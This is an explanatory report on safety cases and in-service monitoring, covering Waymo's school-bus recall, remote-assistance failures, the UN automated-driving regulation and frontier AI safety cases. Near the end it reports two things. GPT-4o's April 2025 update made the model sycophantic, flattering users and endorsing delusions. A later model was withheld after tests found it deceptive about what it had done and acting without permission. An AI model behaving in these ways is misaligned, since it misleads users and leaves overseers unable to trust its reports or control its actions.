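Cruise's car drove off with a woman underneath it because engineers had programmed it to clear the lane after a side collision. Two years later, Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses because of software meant to keep them out of other vehicles' way. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet, is the largest robotaxi operator in the United States.

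American drivers must stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and swings out its stop arm, and stay stopped until the arm goes back in. In Texas, section 545.066 of the Transportation Code requires this. Developers of self-driving cars, including Waymo, had therefore already identified this hazard.

### How an update undid a known rule

According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the driving software had long included features to avoid holding up priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. On 20 August 2025, Waymo released a version that predicted other road users' intentions in a new way, and had installed it widely by mid-September. With this version, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the path while the bus's stop arm was still out.

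It is sensible for a car to make room for a bus that is about to move and to wait for one that is loading children. The fault was a new combination, as with the road worker holding a stop sign, but this time it was a combination of parts of the software. In ISO's terms, a scenario that the cars had apparently handled well moved back from Area 1 to Area 3 without anyone noticing.

The school bus problem could not have been predicted from a service record. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the notice that opened the federal investigation, puts the fleet's total at over 100 million miles by July 2025, all driven before the August release. A maturity rating that credited those miles would have been high, but it would have described software that Waymo was about to replace.

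Replaying recordings of school-bus stops through the new version might have caught the fault, if the recordings included the kind of traffic that led the software to treat the car as blocking the way. A replay is reliable until the new version acts differently from the recording, and here the first difference, the car starting to move, would have been the failure.

### From the first event to the review

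The table sets Waymo's account beside the records of federal agencies and the Austin school district, where most of the documented violations took place.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 September 2025 | Waymo's monitoring records a car that slows to 5 mph for a school bus and then drives on. In Atlanta, a car drives round a bus as students get off |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation, prompted by a media report of the Atlanta incident |
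| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee orders a fix outside the normal release schedule |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the fix in stages |
| 20 November | The Austin district reports 19 violations since the start of the school year |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall of 3,067 cars, all of which already have the fix |
| 12 January 2026 | A car passes a bus in Austin after a remote assistant gives it a wrong answer |
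| 25 March | Another car passes a bus in Austin |
| 6 November | NHTSA opens a review of whether the recall worked |

Waymo's monitoring worked roughly as a safety performance indicator should. Engineers noticed in October that cars were passing buses more often, and they found the reason. Still, it took eight weeks from the first known event until every car had the fix. Waymo links 12 citations and no collisions to the fault during that time.

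### Did the fix work?

In *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), Austin ISD's lawyers complained that five of the 19 violations came after 5 November, when Waymo had assured them that software updates were in place. In one of those five, the car drove past the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The lawyers concluded that the updates were not working.

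That conclusion was premature, as was the assurance. Waymo had only begun installing the fix on 5 November, and the latest violation known to the district at that point was on 14 November, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* (2025). Some or all of the five cars may still have been running the old version.

Later violations can't be explained this way. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* gives the district's count as 24 by mid-January, and The Texas Tribune (2026) reported 25 tickets by 9 March. If each violation led to one ticket, there were six in the 16 weeks after the rollout. At the district's earlier average of 1.5 a week, there would have been 24 in that period, or about 20 excluding three weeks of holidays. So violations fell by roughly 70 to 75%, assuming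 that Waymo drove at least as much in Austin as before. A drop that large is very unlikely to be chance, so the fix, or something else Waymo did at the same time, reduced violations substantially but didn't end them.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a *recall query* covering 2,895 cars. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, a Reuters report, states that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. This could be true even if the weekly rate had dropped sharply, because the fault had been widespread for only about two months before the rollout ended, and NHTSA went on collecting incidents for up to a year afterwards.

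NHTSA withheld the total, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes, but one can work out a rough minimum. If the agency counted all 19 of Austin's early violations, it must have counted at least 20 later ones, and only about seven of those are known Austin cases. The others would have happened in other cities or without a ticket.

Waymo replies that it has significantly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and has received no citations since March 2026. This is encouraging, although schools were closed for part of that time. A citation also requires somebody to record the car and report it, and the first event on Waymo's own list led to no citation.

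Comparisons with human drivers are less reliable. Waymo believed that the fix had made its cars better than people at handling stopped school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). An article in School Transportation News puts the violation rate for Waymo's cars at 65 times the human rate, because one in four of them had passed a bus illegally, compared with one in 263 other vehicles. But a robotaxi that works all day meets far more school buses than a commuter's car, so the useful figure is violations per encounter. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked Waymo how often each car had met a stopped school bus, so NHTSA, at least, should now be able to calculate that figure.

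### A wrong answer from Michigan

The best-documented violation after the rollout had a different cause from the one Waymo had fixed. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of it. On the morning of 12 January, an empty Waymo car came towards a school bus that was picking up students in Austin, and it was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a question to a remote assistant, a person who helps driverless cars decide what to do: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the driver behind followed. Six vehicles passed the bus during that stop, five of them driven by people.

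Remote assistance is the industry's main answer to surprises that the software can't handle. Koopman thinks robotaxis are not viable without it outside very restricted conditions. He names four things that have to go right:

1. The car has to recognise that it needs help.
2. The assistant has to understand the scene, including what happened before the request.
3. The assistant needs enough time and control to resolve the problem.
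4. The assistant's mistakes, which the car can't correct, have to be rare enough.

The first condition is technically the hardest to meet, because learned systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations. The car met it here but failed the fourth, and perhaps also the second if the assistant had a poor view of the bus.

Koopman's example of the fourth is an assistant who gets the colour of a traffic light wrong, when the car has no way to discover the mistake in time. The car at the school bus, however, had already stopped, so it could have responded to "No" by asking a second person or waiting for the bus to move. If assistants answered this question wrongly once in 200 times and the fleet asked it 1,000 times a week, there would be five illegal passes a week. If the car moved only when two assistants agreed, and their mistakes were independent, there would be one every 40 weeks.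 Real mistakes would overlap more, since both assistants would be looking at the same pictures.

The incident also matters for the safety case, because a claim that the car stays stopped for a school bus depends on the people who respond to its requests for help. An indicator that monitors only the software would miss some of the ways the claim could be false.

### Seven buses in a car park

In early December, between the rollout and the January incident, the district's transport director, Kris Hafezizadeh, offered Waymo a car park and school buses for testing. He told School Transportation News that Waymo brought two cars to a four-hour session, for which he supplied seven buses from different manufacturers. Waymo's cars committed two or three more violations after the session.

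Koopman cites a WIRED report of 29 March 2026 on the district's efforts as evidence that training a car to handle an edge case may not work. He speculates that the reason may be *end-to-end* learning, in which engineers train one large network to turn sensor data into driving decisions, instead of building separate parts for seeing, predicting and planning. This produces sophisticated driving with less engineering at the start, but if the network learns a bad behavior, there may be no particular part to repair, and engineers have to work out which new training data would change that behavior.

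The conjecture is plausible, but the school bus incidents are weak evidence for it. By Waymo's account, engineers traced the original fault to a change in prediction that interfered with another feature and produced the wrong priority, so the fault was not an untraceable habit. They then changed the priority so that staying stopped for a school bus took precedence over making room. The January violation happened because a person gave the wrong answer, so no bad habit is needed to explain it.

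The session in the car park may have failed for more ordinary reasons. Footage of seven kinds of bus helps a car that can't recognise buses. By Waymo's account, its cars did recognise them and went wrong in deciding when to move off, which depended on the surrounding traffic, and a car park has little of that. Four hours is also short. If each car made a staged stop every five minutes, the two together would have made 96. For a fault that appeared in one stop in 100, the chance of seeing it even once would have been

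1 − 0.99^96 ≈ 62%.

Hafezizadeh also said that some cars had passed buses without stopping. That doesn't fit Waymo's description of cars that stopped or were stopping and then moved on too early, so there may have been another cause. NHTSA's review is supposed to establish the causes of the later incidents. Koopman's conjecture would gain support if many of them resulted from decisions by the software alone, of the kind Waymo had already tried to correct.

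### A request to stay off the road

In November, the district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon until the software was fixed. Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an e-mail from NHTSA, asked Waymo whether it had done so or planned to. Waymo declined the district's request. The district's police chief, quoted in WSMV's *Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say* (2025), said the company disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk.

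Waymo has a respectable argument against a pause. By its own figures, reported in BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*, its cars have 80% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers do. If the cars are off the road, many passengers will travel with a human driver instead. If the Austin fleet drives 20,000 miles a day in the hours at issue (an invented figure), it would have covered 160,000 miles in the eight school days from 5 to 14 November, when five violations occurred. At the human injury rate that Kalra and Paddock used, that distance leads to about 0.12 injuries, and at Waymo's claimed rate to about 0.02. A pause would therefore have led to about 0.1 more injuries in crashes. It would have prevented more injuries than that only if more than one illegal pass in 50 hit a child, which seems too high a rate.

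This argument is weak because it compares a full pause only with doing nothing. Waymo could have told every car to wait until the school bus drove away, even if the car's software calculated that it was in the way, and to call a supervisor if the bus stayed for more than a few minutes. That would have delayed some passengers and annoyed some drivers. The calculation also treats all injuries alike, although the children at the bus stop hadn't chosen to take part.

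Waymo can restrict its cars quickly when it wants to. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an empty car that came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road on 20 April 2026. The car detected that the water might be too deep, slowed down and drove on. The same day, Waymo limited where and when its cars could drive if there was a raised risk of flooding on faster roads. It filed a recall of 3,791 cars on 6 May, while still working on a permanent remedy. Avoiding flood water disrupts service little in most weeks, though, while the district's request would have restricted the cars for eight hours of every school day.

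### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

In December 2025, a fire caused a large power cut in San Francisco that knocked out traffic lights. According to HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix as New Crash Involving Child Raises*, Waymo's cars stalled at the dark lights and blocked streets. They held up one emergency vehicle for 40 minutes, people had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand, and Waymo shut down its service. These figures may be unreliable, because HeadTopics is a news aggregator that gets details of the January bus incident wrong.

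Waymo gave its explanation a few days after the power cut. Its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that this is right. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the cut. But many cars asked for confirmation at about the same time, so the requests piled up and cars stood waiting for answers.

A simple model shows how quickly this can happen. Imagine 1,000 cars and 20 assistants, each of whom needs a minute per request, so that together they can answer 1,200 an hour. On a normal day, each car asks for help once every two hours. That makes 500 requests an hour, and nobody waits long. In the power cut, each car needs an answer after every 12 minutes of driving. The assistants still answer only 1,200 requests an hour, so each car gets its turn every

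1,000 / 1,200 hours = 50 minutes.

Each car drives for 12 minutes out of every 50 and waits for the other 38. At any moment about 760 of the 1,000 cars are stopped, many of them at junctions, even though every car and every assistant is working as intended.

Mileage could not have revealed this danger, because it came from many cars requesting help at once, and a total of miles doesn't show how many did. If Waymo had sent one car at a time through dark junctions ten thousand times, an idle assistant would have answered each request within seconds, and the record would have been perfect. The methods described earlier for drawing conclusions from miles assume that events are independent, but a power cut affects every car in the district in the same minute. Even that day's average looks good. If each of the 63 cars got stuck at a single signal, the fleet got through about 110 dark signals for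 every failure.

People could still have foreseen the problem. Power cuts are common, and robotaxis had already got stuck together in San Francisco when a concert overloaded the phone network. It would have been enough to switch off the traffic lights in half a simulated city, count the cars' requests and compare the total with the number of staff on duty. An assessor could ask for the result of such a drill before release and grade it. A well-designed rating might have worked for this hazard because the weak point was an organisation's capacity, not an unknown quirk of a neural network.

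Waymo could hire more assistants, but in the model it would need more than four times as many to keep up, and most of them would be idle on ordinary days. Koopman asks whether robotaxi companies can afford enough assistants even for normal operation. Waymo instead gave its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions with fewer human checks, which reduces the queue. The effect on safety depends on how often those checks had prevented mistakes and how often they had caused them, as happened in Austin.

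Koopman also wants companies to plan for hurricanes and earthquakes before they experience one. An earthquake could knock out the traffic lights and the phone network at the same time, and the cars then couldn't contact anyone for help.

### A good record with bad patches

Waymo's method for judging its own safety allows for surprises. *Building a Credible Case for Safety*, which Francesca Favarò and colleagues at Waymo published in 2023, sets out a safety case whose top claim is the absence of unreasonable risk. Waymo treats its judgment at release as a prediction and keeps checking it against what happens in service. The recall report shows part of this process, in which monitoring led to an analysis, a committee's decision and a fix. Waymo has published the method but not the safety case itself, so outsiders can't tell whether the claims about school buses now cover the remote assistants.

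Waymo's overall record looks very good. Besides the 80% reduction in crashes with injuries, Waymo claims 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer involving pedestrians, according to BGR. HeadTopics gives a newer figure of 95% for crashes with serious injuries.

Percentages like these are based on few events. In an invented example where human drivers would have had 30 serious crashes over the same distance and Waymo's cars had 3, the reduction would be 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from 71% to 98%. Even a 71% reduction would be a large improvement. The expected number of deaths is too small for a firm comparison. If the fleet has kept up the two million miles a week that NHTSA gave in October 2025, it had driven about 240 million miles by November 2026. Human drivers would cause about 2.6 deaths over that distance, based on Kalra and Paddock's figures.

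In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman says a fair comparison has to account for the roads, the weather, the age of the cars and who drives them. He thinks the industry has made some progress on this.

Even if Waymo's safety record is as good as the company claims, it contains almost no information about school buses. Two million miles a week is about 100 million a year, over which human drivers would cause 77 reported injuries and Waymo's cars, very roughly, 15. If the fleet illegally passed 50 school buses a year and one pass in 1,000 hit a child, that would add one injured child every 20 years, or 0.3% of the total. If the passes became ten times as common, the expected total would rise by 3%, which would be undetectable because the annual number varies by about four through chance.

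Koopman calls such cases *risk hot spots*, meaning incidents that share an identifiable feature. He again proposes a set of safety constraints, which include doing no more harm than human drivers and obeying the rules of the road about as well as a reasonable driver. Waymo may have met the first of these and failed the second at school buses.

Recalls have the opposite weakness, because regulators order or accept them when they can point to a specific defect. Koopman imagines a city full of robotaxis that drive like average 18-year-olds. They would crash more often than the drivers they replaced, but there might never be a recall because there would be no single fault to repair. The overall crash rate would reveal that problem. It is therefore mainly useful for deciding whether the fleet should be on the road at all, while the hot spots help decide where, when and under what restrictions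 it should operate.

California has treated restricting Waymo's cars and fixing them as separate questions. In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars after several drove past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). In November, after a series of incidents in construction zones, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from freeways, although the company had no remedy ready for closed lanes. Waymo then stopped using freeways across the country and filed another recall (The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*).

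## The UN regulation on automated driving: monitoring in service by law

California could bar Waymo from freeways because the company needs the state's permit to use them. Georgia, where a Waymo car drove round a school bus in 2025, issues no such permit. *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (Ahsan, Al Hasan and colleagues, 2026) found that Georgia and North Carolina require only registration, insurance and compliance with existing law. Arizona and Washington also require reports after release and a plan for dealing with the police, while California, Pennsylvania, Texas and the District of Columbia require permission in advance.

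In June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving, which require a safety case and continued reporting after approval. The forum, WP.29, is part of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), but its members include China, Japan and the United States.

### Adopted, but not yet in force

On 24 June 2026, WP.29 adopted the same technical requirements twice, under two treaties with different members.

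UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members approve vehicle types and recognise one another's approvals. The United Nations (2026) gave members six months from 30 July to object. The regulation takes effect at the end of that period unless more than a fifth of the 62 members object, so 13 objections would stop it. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an AFP report, quotes a UN official who expects the regulation to take effect in January 2027. No country applies it until it takes effect, when it will bind every member that hasn't objected or opted out.

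Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, Canada and China and does not provide for mutual recognition. Twelve parties, including the European Union, voted for the regulation and three abstained, according to the session report on GlobalAutoRegs' web page *ADS* (2026). The vote does not change any national law. Each party is expected to start its own process for adopting all or part of the text, according to a notice in the US Federal Register. China is writing mandatory standards with more detailed requirements, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). In the United States, NHTSA asked for public comments on a draft of the regulation.

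Both texts cover vehicles that can do all the driving within a defined operational design domain. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), that includes SAE Level 3, where a person must take over when prompted.

### What a manufacturer has to do

The first requirement is a *safety management system*, meaning the people, responsibilities and procedures a company uses to control risk throughout the product's life. Auditors examine this system, and Uber's self-driving unit, which had no safety division or formal safety plan in 2018, would presumably have failed. Like a maturity rating, though, the audit can't identify a hazard that the company has overlooked.

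The manufacturer must also submit a safety case. It has to show that the system meets the requirements and is "free from unreasonable risk", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. The regulation sets no single performance figure, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), so somebody still has to decide what risk is reasonable. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) acknowledges that a trustworthy safety case needs a reference for that decision, and cites a study in which expert assessors judged people's driving to establish what competent driving is.

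An annex to the regulation lists some of the hazards, including ways in which pedestrians, cyclists and animals may behave. Like UL 4600's prompts, the list helps prevent hazards from being missed. What it should cover is still disputed. Sentient Futures proposed counting animals as road users, and some experts asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects. The working group postponed the decision.

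The three forms of testing are simulation, track tests and driving on real roads. Manufacturers have to show that each method is credible. NASA's scale addresses the same need for spacecraft. But tests carry less weight than in most vehicle regulation. Japan's representative told WP.29 that the drafts relied more on the other three parts than on strict pass/fail criteria, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*.

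The fourth part, *in-service monitoring and reporting*, begins when the car is in use. The manufacturer must report "critical and significant occurrences" to the authority. The working group has prepared guidance that includes separate templates for urgent short-term reports and periodic reports, and also covers safety performance indicators (SPIs). Cars must store safety-relevant data for analysis. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment* describes the purpose of in-service monitoring as an early indication that a car is behaving differently from the one that passed the assessment.

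The 1958 agreement lets authorities act on a report. If vehicles don't conform to the approved type or the requirements, the country that approved them must have the manufacturer correct this, and can withdraw the approval. If road safety is at risk, other members can prohibit the sale and use of the vehicles on their own territory. But an approved car may conform to its type and still have a hazard that nobody listed. The authority then has to show that the car breaches one of the broad performance requirements, or that its risk is unreasonable after all.

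### A tow rope

Suppose Regulation No. 185 is in force and an approved robotaxi comes up beside a car towing another with a rope. The software detects two slow cars with a gap between them and starts to move into the gap. At the last moment the laser sensor detects the rope, and the robotaxi brakes. Nobody is hurt. The safety case contains a claim that the robotaxi enters only free gaps, but no one who worked on the safety case had thought of tow ropes.

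Someone first has to notice the sudden stop. The robotaxi stores data, but a stop with no impact may not trigger the recorder that saves data around a crash. An engineer will probably look at the recording if the manufacturer has a safety performance indicator (SPI) for hard braking during lane changes, but if the manufacturer monitors only collisions, the stop may go unnoticed among millions of uneventful trips.

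The manufacturer then has to decide whether the event is reportable. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposal under which reportable failures include "systematic or repeated deviations" from the driving requirements. The rope has caused trouble only once, so the deviation isn't repeated, but it is arguably systematic because the same software would probably do the same thing at the next rope. An engineer could reasonably read the wording either way.

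If the company reports the event, its safety management system should then lead to an analysis and a fix. In April 2026, the European Commission proposed an explanation that links monitoring and reporting to analysis, updates and continuous improvement. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the Commission removed the word "expected" to avoid implying an obligation. An auditor can therefore check that the company has a process for learning from events, but would find it harder to require a particular change in response to this event.

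The engineers retrain the network to recognise tow ropes. Under UN vehicle regulations, a manufacturer normally has to notify the authority when it modifies an approved type, and the authority decides whether to extend the approval or require a new one. For software that changes every month, how often the manufacturer must notify the authority depends on which updates count as modifications.

If this update counts, the authority can ask for a corrected claim and the evidence behind the update. The corrected claim might be that the car enters a gap between two vehicles only after checking whether they are connected. But the company could argue that the old claim was never false, since the robotaxi did stop before the rope, and the safety case would then stay as it was.

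So the manufacturer's own judgement decides whether anyone notices the event, whether it is reportable, what caused it and whether the argument has to change. If the company gets each of these right 80% of the time, independently, the chance that the rope reaches the safety case is

0.8^4 ≈ 41%.

A company that has dismissed the first rope event as a curiosity will probably dismiss the second for the same reason. The chance that at least one of ten such events gets through is therefore lower than if the company judged each one independently, which would make it almost certain.

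If the rope had injured a cyclist, the first two judgements would hardly have mattered, because the police, the victim and the newspapers would have known about it. The rules therefore work most reliably after somebody has been hurt, although monitoring near misses could do the most good.

### Three other regimes

EU Regulation 2022/1426, which applies to fully automated vehicles, had already combined some of these elements. Its preamble provides for a safety management system, an assessment of whether the manufacturer's safety concept covers the relevant scenarios, hazards and risks, and reports of in-use data. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 gives more of the work to the government, which must monitor the cars' performance itself. The government has aimed to implement the whole scheme in the second half of 2027. In the United States, the main federal source of information is NHTSA's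 Standing General Order on crash reporting, last amended in June 2025.

| | EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | United States (federal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before release** | An authority approves the vehicle type after assessing the safety concept and the validation results | The government authorises a car that can drive itself safely and legally; the benchmark is a careful and competent human driver | No approval; the manufacturer certifies that the vehicle meets standards written without driverless cars in mind |
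| **In use** | The manufacturer sends specified data to approval authorities | Companies supply safety information; the government monitors performance and publishes an annual report | Companies report the more serious crashes within five days and others monthly |
| **If something is wrong** | The authority can require correction or withdraw the approval | The government can restrict, suspend or withdraw the authorisation and fine the company | NHTSA can investigate a defect and order a recall |

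No US federal law requires a safety case. In an August 2026 paper, Ahsan and colleagues list mandatory submission only as one of the options under discussion. A House bill, the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, would introduce such a requirement.

### Can authorities rely on the reports?

A company that reports fully may look worse than a competitor that doesn't, so companies have a reason to report less. Cruise's first two reports to NHTSA left out that its car had dragged a woman. Britain makes it a crime to withhold safety information, and a more serious one if somebody dies or is badly injured as a result. This deters deliberate concealment, but it doesn't deter an engineer from leaving out a detail, such as a tow rope, that they honestly consider unimportant.

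Regulators could also check a company's reports against independent records. If school bus cameras recorded 25 illegal passes by the company's cars and its reports included only 15 of them, the company would be reporting about 60% of such events. This check works only where independent recordings exist, such as those from the cameras on Austin's school buses. Most near misses have no witness with a reason to keep a recording.

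The proposed UN guidance would make companies report departures from remote assistance "as described in the Safety case". The wrong answer from Michigan that sent a Waymo car past a school bus might well qualify. But a company that describes its remote assistance vaguely would have fewer departures to report, which gives companies some incentive to write a poor safety case. An authority should therefore refuse vague descriptions at approval, when it has the most leverage.

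Crash reports alone miss too much. None of the violations that Waymo linked to its August 2025 update involved a collision, so the US order would not have brought them to NHTSA's attention. The agency acted on a media report. Crash reporting is still worth keeping, because crashes are easy to define and hard to argue about, whereas "significant occurrence" leaves room for dispute. The UN rules cover both. According to GlobalAutoRegs, one proposal would delete "collision" as an example of a failure to meet the requirements. This seems reasonable as long as serious crashes remain reportable as critical occurrences, since a stationary car hit from behind may have met every requirement.

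Secrecy is harder to settle because manufacturers will hesitate to describe a weakness frankly if competitors can read about it the next week. NHTSA publishes its crash reports but lets companies ask it to withhold the descriptions as confidential. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN working group has finished its guidance on confidentiality and publication. Whatever companies are allowed to keep confidential, other manufacturers need to learn about the hazard itself. An authority could describe the hazard, for example that a car tried to drive between two vehicles joined by a rope, without naming the company or revealing anything about its software. The group is also working on guidance for turning reported events into test scenarios, which could inform other manufacturers in much the same way.

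Government officials also have to read these reports. AFP cites an International Energy Agency estimate of 8,000 robotaxis in China and the United States in 2025, and a forecast of at least 700,000 worldwide by 2035. If each car produced one reportable occurrence a year and an official spent an hour on each occurrence, the 2025 fleet would occupy about five people working 1,700 hours a year, and the 2035 fleet more than 400. Ahsan and colleagues judge that permits with formal review put the heaviest burden on state agencies. Thresholds and periodic summaries reduce the reading, but they do so by letting manufacturers decide what goes into the summary.

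Mutual recognition saves the most work, because 62 authorities don't each have to study the same safety case. It also makes many countries dependent on a few. In reply to a question from Switzerland, Britain's representative said that the rules on an authority's competence applied only to countries that grant approvals, not to those that merely accept them, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A country could therefore have thousands of approved cars on its streets and nobody qualified to question their safety cases. Manufacturers also have some choice of where to apply, and may prefer an authority that asks fewer questions.

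### Does a permit lapse when the argument does?

None of these regimes automatically ends permission to operate when the safety case goes out of date. The UN regulation comes closest, since it requires a safety case at approval, audits of the organisation that maintains it and reports from the field. A modification to the vehicle can bring the safety case back before the authority, but a surprise in service might not if it leads to no modification.

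The British government can withdraw a car's authorisation once the car no longer drives safely and legally, whatever the company claims in its documents. This avoids a dispute over wording, but the evidence will often be failures that have already happened on the road. Ahsan and colleagues found that approval in Pennsylvania lasts indefinitely unless there is a material change, and that a company has to apply again if it wants a wider operational design domain. Discovering that an old assumption was false isn't obviously a material change, because the car itself hasn't changed.

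A stricter rule would be easy to write. Within a month of reporting an occurrence, the manufacturer would have to send the authority either a revised safety case or a signed explanation of why the existing one still held. If it sent neither, the approval would lapse. In the case of the tow rope, an official would see the company's reasons for leaving the claim about free gaps unchanged and could reject them. However, the manufacturer would still decide whether to report an occurrence, and the added obligation would give it another reason not to.

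The UN working group has time to consider such changes. GlobalAutoRegs describes a second phase of at least two rounds of amendments, with the final drafts due by January 2029. It also reports that in October 2026 the European Commission suggested requiring an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet. Such a plan could have helped Waymo when the traffic lights went out in San Francisco in December 2025.

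## Safety cases for frontier AI models: the same method applied to software services

Failures that affect a whole fleet at once are unusual for robotaxis but normal for online AI services, because everyone uses the same model. When a developer updates a chatbot, a new fault can reach hundreds of millions of people within a day. Since 2024, researchers have been working out how to write safety cases for *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose models.

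### A safety case that software can check

In December 2024, Cârlan and colleagues proposed in *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* to borrow a method from self-driving cars. They combine safety performance indicators (SPIs) with *checkable safety arguments*, whose parts software can check for consistency with one another and with the current product. A *dynamic safety case management system* uses both to help people build a safety case and keep revising it, and partly automates the work.

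Their example is a template for offensive cyber capabilities. It builds on an "inability" argument from UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute. The developer works out how an attacker might use the model, chooses tasks that stand in for the steps of an attack, and shows that the model fails at them. With invented figures, the cycle might run like this:

1. The developer claims that the model can't break into a company network without expert help. It solved 2 of 50 staged tasks, and the safety case allows 5.
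2. The safety case records which version of the model the developer tested, and with which tools. When the developer gives the model a new tool for running code, the records no longer match the product, so the software marks the claim as unsupported.
3. Engineers repeat the tests. The model now solves 9 tasks, which violates the SPI, so the claim is false.
4. The software shows which higher claims relied on this one. Managers decide whether to withdraw the tool, restrict access or add safeguards and change the argument.

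The second step helps because a consistency check can reveal a problem as soon as a change is made, whereas an SPI can reveal it only after something has been measured. But the software can only compare what somebody has written down. If the safety case contains no claim about a certain behaviour, every check can pass even when the model misbehaves in that way.

Cârlan and colleagues demonstrated the system on a template, so their example shows how its parts fit together but not whether it prevents harm in a real service. More than a year later, most work on frontier safety cases still focused on the moment of release, according to Feakins, Habli and Morgan in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). They object that developers call a model safe because they can't find anything wrong with it at release. They write that aerospace engines are safe because of engineering decisions throughout development,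 and that tests are only one part of the safety argument.

Feakins and colleagues also criticise the cyber template for citing evidence for the claim that the model poses no risk of novel cyberattacks without arguing why that evidence is enough. Automated updates wouldn't supply the missing argument.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it then offered in its chatbot, ChatGPT. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much emphasis on short-term feedback. A few days later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) described the checks OpenAI had run before release and why they had failed.

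OpenAI trains its models partly by *reinforcement learning*. The model writes answers, the company scores them by several measures, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. The fault therefore probably came from a new combination, as did the one in Waymo's software that sent cars past school buses.

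| Check before release | What it measured | What happened with the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Standard tests | Maths, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness | The results generally looked good |
| Hands-on testing by experienced staff | How the model feels to use | Some testers found its behaviour slightly off and worried about its tone and style |
| Safety tests | Mainly help for malicious users, and answers on subjects such as suicide and health | No release test tracked sycophancy |
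| A/B test, in which a small number of users try the new version | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

OpenAI had already listed sycophancy as a hazard. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, has a section against it. Staff had also discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. But nobody had turned the rule into a claim with a threshold, and research on related problems, such as emotional reliance, was not yet part of the release process.

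A rating that included a simple test could have exposed the problem before release. Suppose engineers write 200 messages, each from a user describing a plainly bad plan, and the model passes if it endorses at most 4 of the plans. If the old version endorses 1% of such plans and the new one 8% (both figures are invented), the old version has about a 5% chance of failing, and the new one has less than a 0.1% chance of passing.

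The A/B test was worse than no test because flattery, unlike most faults, can please the people it misleads, and so it raised the model's score. OpenAI went with the good numbers despite the testers' unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call". A maturity rating based on the same numbers would also have been high.

The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from usage data and feedback that something was wrong. VentureBeat (2025) described widespread reports that the model praised almost any idea and even supported delusions. Late that night, OpenAI changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours, compared with the eight weeks Waymo had needed to get its school-bus fix into every car.

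OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests, try some updates on volunteers first, announce even subtle changes and give more weight to testers' impressions. It also said that it would treat problems such as deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a release. One later decision is some evidence that it kept this last promise. In September 2026, the company withheld a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, the kind of decision it had failed to make in April 2025. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said that in tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done, and went ahead with tasks without asking permission.

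### Where the comparison with vehicles breaks down

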